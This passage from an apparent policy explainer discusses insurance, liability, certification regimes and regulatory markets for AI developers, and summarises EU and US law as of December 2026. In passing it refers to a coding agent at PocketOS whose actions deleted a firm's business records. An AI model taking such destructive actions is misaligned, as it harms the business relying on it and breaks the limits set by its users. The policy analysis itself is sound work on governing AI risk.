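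*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes, to its author's surprise, that a lack of money is not the main problem for the largest AI developers. The richest could pay for a $20 billion accident, although some start-ups could not. Competition may matter more. The paper suggests that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would probably not behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

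It therefore proposes compulsory insurance only for the largest developers and only for catastrophes. They could not use a captive, an insurer they own, because their own money would still pay for their accidents. If they failed to set up a joint insurer, the government would make existing insurers form a pool, which would probably charge the developers more.

Even the best insurance requirement stops working once the harm exceeds what insurers can pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law should treat the most advanced AI the way it treats blasting with dynamite, and recommends punitive damages, which are awards larger than the victim's loss. A court could impose them after a smaller accident that nearly became a catastrophe, while the company can still pay. The court would have to estimate how close the accident came to catastrophe, which is difficult.

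Liability also gives developers little incentive to fund safety research that every developer can use. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author wants liability at the centre of AI governance, acknowledges this limit. A developer that spends $10 million on a better way to test agents cannot charge competitors that copy the method for the accidents it helps them avoid.

### How the law can adopt a standard

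Lawmakers can give a standard legal force without writing its requirements into a statute. The method they choose affects how much a safer firm saves on insurance.

| Method | What the firm does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | Follows an officially recognised standard | Regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers |
| Legal defence | Gets certified | A way to defeat some lawsuits |
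| Licensed verifiers | Chooses to pass an audit by a private body with a government licence | Courts presume that it took reasonable care |
| Regulatory market | Must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator | Permission to operate |

The EU uses the first method for many products, including toys and machinery. Under the AI Act, European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a firm following it meets the corresponding parts of the Act. A firm can comply in other ways, but then has to show that they are good enough. The presumption does not prevent an injured person from suing.

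California's SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its model. Such a defence would make a certificate much more valuable to the developer, but could also make insurance prices a poorer guide to risk.

Suppose each certified firm can be expected to cause $20,000 of harm to outsiders a year, and would normally have to pay for all of it. If the certificate is a complete defence to every claim, the insurer pays only legal costs, the victims bear the $20,000, and a certified firm that halves its risk saves nothing. If the certificate creates only a presumption of reasonable care, and victims overcome it in 30% of cases, the expected payout is $6,000, and halving the risk saves the firm $3,000. A complete defence therefore makes sense only if the standard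 requires nearly all the safeguards worth having.

Such a standard would also be hard to keep current. Trout and colleagues warn that lawmakers could lock in one that is premature, slow to change or easy to game. In the other option they describe, governments would license private verifiers, who would write their own standards and audit firms that volunteer. A government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose certified products kept causing harm, without passing a new law.

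Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a more ambitious version in 2023, which they call regulatory markets. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of harmful errors, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could update them faster than a legislature could. Tomei and colleagues present regulatory markets as one structure in which insurance, auditing and other market mechanisms could operate.

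They might also compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did despite their government certification. The government would need to repeat some of their tests and compare accident rates among their clients, so it would still need its own engineers and incident data.

### The law in December 2026

The standards bodies have missed the April 2025 deadline for the EU's harmonised AI standards, which the Commission requested in 2023. The Commission has proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules until standards and other guidance are available, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 do not create the presumption of conformity. Many agents, including coding agents like the one at PocketOS, would fall outside the high-risk rules anyway.

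The EU's new Product Liability Directive will affect insurers sooner. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if nobody was negligent. The victim still has to prove the defect, but a court can presume one if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement, or if its complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract.

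The directive protects people more than businesses, covering death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If a defective agent's advice led to the awning fire, a café customer with burns could claim against the agent's manufacturer, but PocketOS could not claim for its deleted business records. The Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press. Claims that a deployer was careless therefore still depend largely on national law.

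California has moved away from liability. Its governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm, and later signed SB 53, which focuses on reporting. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues still described licensed verifiers as a proposal.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if they published specified information about their models. Both will lapse unless they pass before a new Congress begins in January 2027. For now, what an American insurer has to pay when an agent harms an outsider depends mostly on each state's negligence and product liability law.
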